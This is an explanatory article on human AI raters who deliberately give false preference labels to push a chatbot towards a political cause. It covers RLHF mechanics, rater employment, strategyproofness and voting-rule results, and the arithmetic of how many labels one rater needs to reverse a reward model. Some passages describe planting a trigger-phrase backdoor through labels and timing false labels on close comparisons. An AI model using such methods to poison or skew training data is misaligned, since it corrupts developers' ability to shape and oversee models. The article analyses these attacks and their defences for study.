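# Deliberate ideological misreporting by individual AI raters

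## What an AI rater does, and what counts as misreporting for a cause

AI companies pay raters, also called annotators, labelers or tutors, to mark the better of a model's answers and sometimes rewrite the bad ones. The companies then train the model on the results, which gives raters some influence over how it talks about any subject, including abortion, immigration and war. Deliberate ideological misreporting means giving a label that the rater does not believe her instructions call for, in order to make the model lean towards her cause.

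As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a paid rater deliberately misreporting for a cause. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) does list, as separate problems, raters who hold harmful opinions and raters who set out to poison the data. People disagree about how much one such rater could achieve. Her labels might steer a model, or they might have little effect among thousands of others, or the company's own choices might determine the model's politics regardless.

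### From one label to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions using example answers that people wrote, but this method has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that qualities such as politeness or safety rarely have a single correct answer, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore ask for comparisons as well.

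Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on chatbot answers, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, while another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and advises checking. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The training label consists of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. When several people judge the same pair, the developer first combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

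The developer next trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict which answer people would prefer. It gives every answer a score, and a common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here P is the probability that a rater marks answer A as better than answer B, and r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers to the same prompt. The exponential function exp turns any score into a positive number, so the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged.

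The developer observes only the choices, not the scores, and adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible (formally, to maximise the average logarithm of P over all n comparisons). Each comparison has weight 1/n in that average, regardless of who made it or why.

A label also changes the scores more when the reward model assigned that choice a lower probability. The derivative of log P with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability that the model currently assigns to the labelled choice. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, a label for A pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.27, and a label for B pushes them together with a gradient of 0.73. A false label that contradicts the model's current prediction therefore has a stronger effect than the true label would have had. This effect is temporary, though, because each honest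 label on similar answers pushes the scores back.

A label can also affect prompts that no rater saw. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It represents each answer as a list of features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and in the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of these. Changing the weights to fit one label on abortion also changes the scores of other answers that share those features.

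In the final step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This alone would push the chatbot towards any quirks in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. The larger the penalty, the less a skewed reward model can change the chatbot. Casper and colleagues note that developers in practice repeat the cycle, so early labels help to shape the answers that raters compare later.

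Raters do the same task under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on their comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses how much more likely the chatbot now is to give an answer than the starting model was.

### Who does the work, and on what terms

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, keeps many of its raters in-house and calls them AI tutors. In September 2025 the team had about 1,500 workers and contractors at $35 to $65 an hour, as Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*, reported. The company then dismissed at least 500 of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. Most were generalists, and xAI announced that it would expand its specialist tutors tenfold. The dismissed tutors kept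 their pay until the end of their contracts or until 30 November, but lost access to the company's systems at once, as Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* describes, which left an aggrieved tutor little chance of a parting shot.

As part of the promised expansion, xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians in early 2026. But it laid off more tutors in March, and by June it had paused hiring with hundreds of tutors still on the team, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. That month it put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite business, in charge of the team, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. By September the company, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, was still using its tutors. The Straits Times' *SpaceX discusses buying data for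 AI models from failed startups* adds that Garabedian had been working to quell discontent on the team.

Pay has risen for specialist raters. xAI's *Business Expert* (2026), an April job advertisement for people with experience in human resources, offers $45 to $100 an hour in the United States. The work can be full-time, part-time or freelance, and can be done from almost anywhere. Freelancers set their own hours, typically about ten a week on most projects. xAI also wants people who can follow "evolving instructions". The right label can therefore change from one month to the next, which matters when judging whether a rater has misreported.

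Other developers rely mostly on contractors from outside firms, whose terms can be far worse. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* puts pay at $10 to $25 an hour for American annotators and as little as $2 for Kenyans doing the same type of work. In one survey of 250 labelers, respondents spent an average of more than six hours on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking qualifying tests. Many labelers do not know who the client is, and projects go by code names such as "Crab Generation". A labeler who doesn't know the client could still report falsely, but she could not choose which model to influence, whereas a tutor at xAI knows whose chatbot she is correcting.

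### How much of the judging machines now do

AI raters now make some of the comparisons that people used to make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human feedback as a bottleneck that worsened as models grew, and AI judges as a partial replacement for it. In the most common arrangement, a developer writes a list of principles, often called a constitution, and a separate AI system applies them. It reads two answers and picks, for example, the less harmful one, producing preference data that a human rater would otherwise have supplied. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that on summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators showed no statistically significant preference between models trained on AI judgments and models trained on human ones.

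Written grading criteria, or rubrics, have also spread. *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically, which include most political questions. It also notes that researchers now use rubrics to generate artificial comparisons, which blurs the line between the two. These works show the direction of the change much better than its size. Some human judging remains, since xAI was still paying for it in September, but we lack a firm percentage for the major chatbots.

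AI judging leaves a human rater with a cause fewer comparisons to misreport, but it lets anyone who writes or tests the judge's rules influence every comparison it makes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that under AI judging a model's preferences trace back to whatever does the labelling rather than to a sample of people. The 2025 paper on GRAPE repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and of AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias. Noise from many people tends to average out as labels accumulate, whereas a slant in an AI judge or its rules recurs in every label.

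### One contested comparison, four behaviours

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal after twelve weeks, and a rater compares two answers. Under the guidelines, the developer's written instructions to raters, the rater should choose the more balanced one. Both answers present both positions. The rater chooses answer A, which gives more room to the case for restriction, over answer B, which gives the two sides equal room but argues each a little flatly.

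She may honestly disagree with her colleagues about what balance is. If she takes it to mean that each side gets its strongest argument, A may well win despite the unequal lengths, and a rater with the opposite politics who read the guidelines the same way would mark A too.

Or she may oppose abortion and see the arguments for restriction as plain statements of fact, so that A looks balanced to her and B looks grudging. She believes she is following the guidelines by choosing A. This is sincere bias, because her convictions shaped the label without her intending it.

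In deliberate misreporting, she knows that B is the more balanced answer but marks A anyway, because she wants future chatbots to give more space to the case for restricting abortion. A supporter of abortion rights could do the same in the other direction.

Finally, she may refuse to judge such prompts and tell her employer why, or she may click at random to spoil the dataset. Neither is misreporting for a cause, because an open refusal produces no false labels and random clicking is meant to damage the data, not to push it in a political direction. Raters' best-known protests have been open and about working conditions. For example, Privacy International cites a May 2024 letter to President Biden in which 97 data labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi demanded an end to their exploitation.

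To identify a misreporter, we can ask whether the rater would give the same label if she knew it could not affect the model. If the company told her that the batch was an exercise and that it would delete every label afterwards, a rater who honestly disagrees would still mark A, and so would a sincerely biased one. A misreporter would have no reason to mark A and would mark B. The test also rules out some people who give bad labels for reasons unrelated to any cause, such as a contractor who always clicks the left-hand answer to save time, or one who marks whatever she thinks her supervisor wants to see. It works only if the rater takes equal care in both cases, and some people stop reading closely once nothing depends on the result. It does not by itself separate a misreporter from a saboteur, who would also stop if the labels had no effect. Telling them apart requires asking what each wanted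 the model to become.

Whether a rater is misreporting for a cause depends on her intent, which her labels do not record. If she marks response A as better, the training data hold the same prompt, winner and loser whether she was sincere or acting in bad faith, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for her reasons. A given label therefore does the same harm to the model whether she was lying or mistaken. The pattern of her labels over time can differ, however. Sincere bias will tend to affect all her judgments on the subject, while a misreporter can choose which comparisons to lie about and label the rest honestly and carefully.

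Some raters may not know their own beliefs and motives well enough for the test to give a clear answer. A rater who starts out slanting her labels for a cause can talk herself into believing that fairness requires it.

A further difficulty is that developers do not always make clear what a rater should report. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. In the second, evidence, they help establish a fact about the world or about what the community thinks. In the third, authority, they decide on the public's behalf how the system should behave, which Coyne thinks is plausible only for a representative group and only with the developer's consent.

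Whether a rating counts as misreporting depends on the role the rater was given. If she is asked which answer best fits company policy and picks the one she thinks is right, knowing the company would disagree, she is misreporting, even if her conviction is sincere. If she is asked whether most people would find an answer offensive, she should honestly estimate other people's views. If she is asked whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all, the developer wants her own view, so voting for her cause is not misreporting. Coyne finds that published training methods use raters in all three roles, generally without distinguishing them.

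Employers can also make misreporting harder to define. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok would train on their work and called them the AI's "parents". A worker who heard that could reasonably conclude that her beliefs were welcome in the data. The definition used here therefore depends on what the rater believes her instructions call for, and a rater whose instructions invite her opinion has much less opportunity to misreport.

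### Raters and red-teamers

A rater judges what the company gives her, while a red-teamer is asked to make a model fail and report the failures, and decides what to look for. One job can combine the two. xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), a January advertisement, describes a job paying $50 to $70 an hour that involves assessing Grok's answers, spotting "subtle ideological capture", writing prompts that expose Grok's weaknesses, and helping to define the principles it should follow. Some ordinary raters have similar freedom. Casper and colleagues point to a project at the AI company Anthropic whose raters held open-ended conversations with the model on any subject they liked.

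A red-teamer who chooses her own subjects can steer a model without reporting anything false. If she cares about one side of the abortion debate, she can spend her week collecting answers that treat that side unfairly and never test the other. A developer that corrects only the failures she reports will then fix the model's unfairness to one side only. The test of intent still applies, but here it concerns whether she would have chosen the same targets if her findings could not change the model. No single report would reveal this, and someone checking her work for accuracy would find no errors.

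## The view that one committed rater can change a model

Several research groups have argued that a single rater could seriously damage a model. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a large feedback project needs so many raters that some may be compromised, and that a rater who writes her own prompts can choose ones where her labels will have an effect. She could create a backdoor by preferring the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the trained model behaves normally until a user types the phrase. A rater with a political cause could use the name of a bill or a candidate as her phrase. Few honest raters would have labelled prompts containing it, so there would be few true labels to outweigh hers.

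A slant can also become entrenched as developers repeat the training cycle. Casper and colleagues warn that once training overrates one kind of answer, that kind gradually replaces the alternatives in the comparisons raters see, so later raters have trouble correcting the mistake.

The same paper called it unclear how feasible such an attack would be, and relied on results from a different method, training on example answers, where attackers had succeeded with very few poisoned examples. It also classed the problem as tractable, its term for problems that developers could address without giving up human feedback, in this case by selecting raters better and checking their work. OpenAI was already doing some of this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Coyne, it tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A partisan who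 could imitate the researchers' judgments during the test would still pass.

### Why exaggeration can pay

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the worry into mathematics. They have in mind raters who misreport to "amplify specific biases and reinforce narratives favorable to their views". In their model there are k raters, and each answer has a list of features, φ. Rater i has a list of weights, θ_i, and the value she places on an answer is the weighted sum of its features:

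r_i(answer) = θ_i · φ(answer)

Each rater labels n comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters. A strategic rater labels as though she had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

The paper tests two published methods for learning from people who disagree, and neither is strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights separately and looks for the answer with the highest total value. It can fail with only two raters. Suppose the first feature measures how fully an answer sets out the case for restricting abortion, and the second how fully it sets out the case for legal access. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both,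 while a one-sided answer scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75, and rater 1 gets a value of 0.5. But she can label as though she also disliked the case for access, with a weight of -1 on the second feature. Her estimated value for the balanced answer then falls to 0, which lowers its total to 0.5, so the one-sided answer wins. This raises rater 1's true value to 0.75 and lowers rater 2's from 0.5 to 0.

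Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one strategic rater destroys almost all the value a model could have had. Nine honest raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of one ninth each, and an activist cares only about slant, with a weight of 1. One answer scores 0.990 on accuracy and has no slant. The other scores 0 on accuracy and 0.1 on slant, but it scores 0.995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. With honest labels, the accurate answer wins by 0.990 to 0.1. If the activist pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the bad answer wins by 0.995 to 0.990, and the true total value falls from 0.990 to 0.1. As the bad answer's slant shrinks toward zero, the loss approaches 100%.

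This example depends heavily on how little the honest raters care. Their nine weights add up to exactly the weight the activist claims. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with a weight of one ninth would pick the accurate answer over the other only about 53% of the time. If each of the nine had a weight of 1, the accurate answer would score about 8.9 and the activist's lie would achieve nothing. The same construction works for a thousand raters only if each honest rater cares 1/999 as much as the activist pretends to. Her lie also does more to block the accurate answer than to advance her cause, since the winning answer has hardly any slant. The result shows that no general guarantee protects a model against one liar, but it is not an estimate of what a typical liar could achieve.

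### The price of making lies pointless

A developer might respond by choosing a training method under which no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method can be k times worse than the best policy in the worst case, so with ten raters it may deliver a tenth of the available value. The proof treats training as an election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, if an election can have three or more outcomes and no voter can gain by lying, then one fixed voter, the dictator, must decide it. (If the rule may use chance, it can also mix several such dictators with rules that choose between two fixed options.) Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worthless to everyone else, and everyone else loves a second answer that the dictator likes almost as much. The dictator's choice is worth 1 in total, while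 the second answer is worth nearly k.

This result matters for the view that one rater can change a model, because it suggests that developers will usually tolerate some reward for lying in order to keep a good model. But real disagreements may be milder than the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that answers each question by picking a rater at random and following her choice, so nobody has a reason to lie. The rule's worst case is unboundedly bad, but on four sets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare. The worst case requires a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority leaning weakly the other way, and that pattern did not appear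 in the data. Some political subjects may come closer to it, since activists often care intensely about questions that most people think little about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the median. Suppose nine raters score a trait of a chatbot's answers, such as how much it should favour one side of a debate, at -0.4, -0.3 and so on up to 0.4. An activist whose true score is 0.5 joins them. The mean of the ten scores is then 0.05, and so is the median, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores in order. If the activist reports 1 instead, the mean doubles to 0.1, but the median doesn't move because her score was already the highest. If the developer allowed it, she could pull the mean to 0.5 by reporting 5, while the median would stay at 0.05 however high she went. She would need allies to raise the median. A second activist with a score of 0.5 would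 bring it to 0.1.

An activist who rates by comparing answers can't type in a score, but she can exaggerate her preference by choosing her side more often than she honestly would. If two answers differ by one unit of the trait, a rater whose true score is 0.5 picks the answer she favours about 62% of the time, and a rater whose score is 1 picks it about 73%.

The full method estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons and takes the median for every feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that the data allow. If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. Because the developer has to estimate them, a rater can still gain something, up to a limit that is roughly proportional to:

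κ × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Quadrupling n halves the limit. The method also comes close to the best policy when there are many raters and each labels a lot, but if the number of raters doubles, each must label about four times as much to keep one of the error terms from growing.

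These conditions are hard to meet for a large chatbot. If d were 4,096, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, √(d/n) would fall to 0.1 only after each rater had made about 410,000 comparisons. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, but in an answer of fixed length, giving one side of a debate more space leaves less for the other. So the median method shows that a defence exists in principle, and a developer could use a rougher version of it, but the guarantee does not apply to today's systems.

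Another option is to pay raters for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, which lists "ideologically motivated" labelers among those a developer may face, describes payment schemes that can draw out truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments would also have the least effect on ideologically motivated raters, who may care more about their cause than the bonus.

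### How pooled labels work like an election

The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues broke keep track of who gave each label or which group she belongs to. Standard RLHF trains one reward model on all the labels, pooled anonymously. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this model ranks answers by an old voting rule, the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Voting theorists already knew that the Borda count can reward misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that raters can have the same incentive, but they did not test this on people.

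A rater can help a favoured answer win by ranking its strongest rival lower than they honestly would. Suppose five raters compare four answers about abortion: a balanced one, one slanted towards restriction, a refusal, and one that is off-topic. Each rater compares every pair, which makes 30 comparisons. Three raters rank the balanced answer first and the slanted one second, and two rank them the other way round. All five rank the refusal third and the off-topic answer last. The balanced answer wins 13 comparisons and the slanted one wins 12, so the reward model scores the balanced one highest.

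Now one of the two raters who like the slanted answer marks both the refusal and the off-topic answer as better than the balanced one. The balanced answer drops to 11 wins, and the slanted one comes first because it still has 12. Two false labels out of 30 have changed the result. Her label for the comparison between the balanced and slanted answers, where a reviewer would be most likely to look for bias, is still honest.

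*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of ways to combine preferences in machine learning, treats raters as strategic once they understand how a developer adds up their labels. It suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate, including rules that always choose an answer if it beats every other one head to head. The lie in the example would fail under such a rule, because the balanced answer would still beat the slanted one by three raters to two and the other answers by four to one.

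The Borda count may also give a sympathetic rater a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. The poorer students lose far more than the richer ones gain, but a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to her. A rater who notices this could decide that a few false labels would make the model fairer. People with very different politics could reason the same way about a minority they consider neglected.

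As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number, so that developers can see where raters' judgments conflict. When they trained one version on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the answers themselves could explain 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. A developer could use this method to find subjects on which raters disagree, but it would not reveal whether any of them was lying.

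### Reports that developers do not average

Red-teamers can change a model more directly, because a developer can act on one convincing report without weighing it against thousands of others. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The paper quotes a US government definition of red teaming that includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and other undesirable behaviour. That definition is broad enough for a tester to report a political slant.

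OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published with the release of its video generator, describes in some detail what happens to these reports. Testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 videos between September and December 2024. They found, for example, that requests set in a medical or fantasy scene weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI built additional protections. It also used the testers' findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocked-term lists and classifier thresholds. These changes apply to every user of the product.

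OpenAI also used testers' prompts in its internal evaluations, along with artificial prompts and prompts from early users. One of these evaluations covered deceptive election content, and a single tester could have a lot of influence on it. OpenAI's evaluation for nudity used about 200 violating samples per category. If the one for elections was of similar size, a tester who supplied 20 examples would have written a tenth of it, whereas 20 comparisons would be a tiny share of a dataset of tens of thousands. If all 20 examples embarrassed the same party, the evaluation would be slanted the same way. OpenAI also says it trained Sora partly on feedback from red-teamers, AI trainers and employees.

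Arguments can change policy as well. Early users, including artists, told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, and this contributed to its decision to let paying users download videos without one. Some artists with early access also used it to protest publicly against the company. The reasons users gave for removing the watermark seem to have mattered more than how many users gave them, although OpenAI was drawing on more than 300 users, not one.

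This is good evidence that red-teamers' reports change products, but much weaker evidence that one red-teamer can change a model's politics. OpenAI credits the testers collectively in its account of the testing and does not trace any fix to one person. Its examples concern sexual content, where staff can easily agree that something has gone wrong, whereas they would argue over a claim that an answer on immigration is unfair. The company also decides which reports to act on. A tester who invented a failure would risk discovery, because an engineer can run the same prompt again. A red-teamer would therefore have a much better chance of influencing a model by reporting real failures selectively than by making them up.

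### What a strategic rater would have to know

A rater who compares answers has a different problem, because she needs to know a lot for her lies to work. One situation in which a lie helps is enough to show that a method is not strategyproof, but the rater has to recognise that she is in such a situation. Suppose that, in the election among the four answers about abortion, two of the other four raters had ranked the refusal first and the balanced answer second, and the other two had ranked them the other way round. With honest labels, the balanced answer would win by 12 comparisons to the refusal's 11. If the activist told the same two lies as before, the refusal would win by 12 to 10, although she likes it less. To avoid this she would have to know roughly how the other raters were voting, and a contractor who has not been told which company she is working for is unlikely to know that.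 Crude slanting, where she favours her side in every comparison, needs much less knowledge, but it can be explained without the theorems about clever misreporting.

How the developer uses the reward model also matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those that users later ask. A rater can then change only which answer she picks, and picking the wrong one works against her. This result doesn't apply to the example with the four answers, because there the developer pushes the chatbot towards the single highest-scoring answer. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the chatbot picks each of two answers about as often as the raters did, so falsely marking the refusal as better would produce more refusals. Real training lies somewhere between the two, because the penalty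 for drifting from the starting model limits the push towards high scores.

Even so, this kind of strategyproofness would do little to reassure a company worried about activists. In these papers, a rater counts as honest if she reports her own preference, even when the company asked her to pick the more balanced answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result therefore doesn't protect against a rater who marks whatever suits her cause. On their account, her influence on any question equals her share of the labels on it, which is tiny if thousands of raters label abortion prompts and considerable if she is one of five.

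None of this work estimates how often raters try to change a model this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters will lie for any gain, however small, without risking their jobs or feeling guilty. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, they also assume that an answer's value is a weighted sum of known features, which may be a poor description of a rater's view of abortion. They leave more complicated preferences to future work.

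## The view that one rater is lost among the others

In early 2023, users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. OpenAI replied with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which described reviewers (its word for raters) who work from written guidelines and can raise questions with staff at weekly meetings. OpenAI had told them not to favour any political group, and it called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. On this account, raters apply the company's rules, and their own politics affect the model only by accident.

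Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), not the post, argue that having many raters limits the influence of any one. In *The Science of Data Collection*, they compare raters with the interviewers who carry out opinion surveys. Each interviewer slightly changes the answers she collects, for instance through her tone. Survey researchers treat these effects as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, so a few interviewers can distort a result, but the effects of many cancel out. Eckman and colleagues recommend that AI training also use many raters, each supplying a reasonable number of labels.

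People who hold this view are thinking of sincere differences between raters. A rater who lies for a cause always pushes in the same direction, so nothing guarantees that someone else will cancel her out. But her influence still shrinks as other people add labels, which is called dilution.

### The arithmetic of dilution

The Bradley-Terry formula can be turned round to give the difference between two answers' scores:

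r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the fraction of labels that favour A, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a company has 1,000 comparisons on abortion, each between a balanced answer, A, and an answer, B, slanted towards restriction. If the raters are honest and favour A 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Suppose one rater supplies ten of the 1,000 labels and always marks B. If she were honest, she would have marked A about six times, so the labels for A fall from 600 to 594, and the gap falls to 0.38. This loss of six labels is smaller than the variation due to chance, since the number favouring A would typically vary by about 15 if the company repeatedly collected 1,000 honest labels.

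If her share of the labels is s, and honest raters favour A with probability p, the gap is:

ln( p(1 − s) / (1 − p(1 − s)) )

With 20% of the labels, she lowers the gap to -0.08, and the reward model now scores the slanted answer higher. The gap changes sign when p(1 − s) equals one half, so on a 60–40 question she needs a sixth of the labels, or 167 out of 1,000.

Training can magnify a small gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a known result about the ideal end point of RLHF, where the chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

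(starting probability) × exp(r/λ)

Suppose that λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, and that the starting model gives the two answers equally often. With honest labels, the trained chatbot gives the balanced answer about 98% of the time. The rater with 1% of the labels leaves this at about 98%, while the rater with 20% cuts it to 31%. But on a question that divides honest raters 51 to 49, even 1% of the labels cuts the balanced answer's frequency from 60% to 55%. One rater therefore has the most power over questions on which the others are almost evenly divided. Judged by the others' own preferences, little is lost when one rater shifts the chatbot's answers to such a question, although a small political tilt could still matter in a chatbot with millions of users.

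A rater's influence on a topic depends on her share of the labels on that topic, not her share of the whole dataset. If 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons are about abortion, a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons picked at random will see about ten on abortion, and she is the harmless rater in the example. A rater who labels only 200 comparisons, all on abortion, supplies 0.2% of the dataset but 20% of the labels on the topic, which is enough to reverse the result there. Dilution therefore works best when the company assigns tasks at random. Eckman and colleagues note that labelers can often see what kind of work a task involves before they accept it, and can often continue for as long as they like. They suggest limiting how many items each person labels, mainly because tired people take shortcuts, but a limit would also stop anyone from dominating a topic. They add that a limit may not make sense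 when raters are expensive to train, so specialists may have much larger shares than generalists.

The arithmetic leaves out two things that would dilute her influence further. First, it treats abortion separately, although a reward model uses many of the same features on every subject. Honest labels that favour balance on gun control therefore also raise the score of balanced answers on abortion. Her influence on abortion would survive this best if her labels rewarded something specific to the subject, such as one side's vocabulary. Second, companies train in several stages with different raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that later stages may override what raters taught the model in an earlier one, and that a finished chatbot probably depends on several reward models. But Casper and colleagues warn that an early slant can become entrenched, and neither paper measures which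 effect is stronger.

### Several people on each item

A company can also ask several people to judge the same comparison and train on the majority's choice. When there are two answers, the majority choice is also the median, so a rater gains no extra influence by feeling strongly. If three people vote, one rater decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. If those two are honest, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of honest raters who prefer the first answer. The probability is 48% when honest raters split 60 to 40 and 9.5% when they split 95 to 5.

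With five voters, one rater decides the outcome when the other four split evenly, which happens 35% of the time on the contested 60–40 question and 1.4% of the time on the clear 95–5 one. Going from three voters to five therefore cuts one rater's chance of deciding by a little over a quarter on the contested question and by about six sevenths on the clear one.

| Honest raters who prefer A | Score gap | Gap if one rater with 1% of labels always marks B | Share of labels she needs to reverse the gap | How often the third of three voters decides |
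|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 17% | 48% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.34 | 38% | 32% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.76 | 47% | 9.5% |

The table assumes that the company trains directly on every label, except in the last column, where three people vote on each comparison.

On contested topics, majority voting barely changes the share of labels that one biased rater needs to reverse the overall result. When honest raters favor the balanced answer 60–40, it wins 65% of honest three-person votes but only 36% of those that include a rater who always votes for B. She would have to sit on about 51% of the panels to reverse the overall result. Because she casts one of the three votes on each panel, that is 17% of all labels, almost the same share that she needs without voting. However, she would have to label about 514 of the 1,000 comparisons instead of 167.

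On clearer topics, where more than about 71% of honest raters prefer A, she can't reverse the result even by sitting on every panel, because the two honest voters on each panel both choose A more than half the time. If 95% preferred A, it would still win about 90% of the panel votes.

These figures assume that every comparison on a topic divides people equally. A real set of abortion prompts would include some with an obvious answer and others that split raters almost evenly. A rater who can tell them apart could save her false labels for the close ones, where her vote decides the result about half the time.

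### What guidelines take out of a rater's hands

A misreporter ignores the guidelines by definition, so they limit her influence mainly by making the other raters agree more. If clear instructions raise agreement among the others from 60% to 95%, she must supply 47% of the labels, rather than 17%, to reverse the majority.

OpenAI published some of its guidelines alongside the February 2023 post. In the Fortune article *‘I can’t answer that’*, Kopytoff (2023) reported that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and had a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. On touchy subjects, ChatGPT was supposed to describe other people's viewpoints without judging whole groups as good or bad. It could write an argument for using more fossil fuels, but it could not argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice. A rater who wanted faster action on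 climate change therefore could not honestly mark down a good argument for fossil fuels just because she disagreed with it.

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it did not write detailed instructions for every kind of input. Some of its guidance was as broad as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", which does not help a rater choose between two answers that both take no position.

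In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that AI trainers doing RLHF would use it as guidelines. In the Spec, OpenAI (2024) wrote that rules "simply aren't the right tool" for deciding how a model should approach controversial topics, and relied instead on default behaviour that customers could override.

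Those defaults now settle many cases. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to explain the laws, norms and viewpoints on a question like euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It also gives examples of good and bad answers. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, for example, an answer that dwells on the country's unfinished work for marginalised communities is a violation. A progressive rater might honestly prefer that answer, but she would know that the company does not. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to these rules.

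Raters still have to use their judgment when both answers are roughly balanced. OpenAI asks for the strongest arguments on each side and wants the model to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". On abortion, a rater must decide which argument on each side is the strongest and whose acceptance counts, since opinion in Poland differs from opinion in Sweden. A partisan could decide both questions in her own favour and defend every label.

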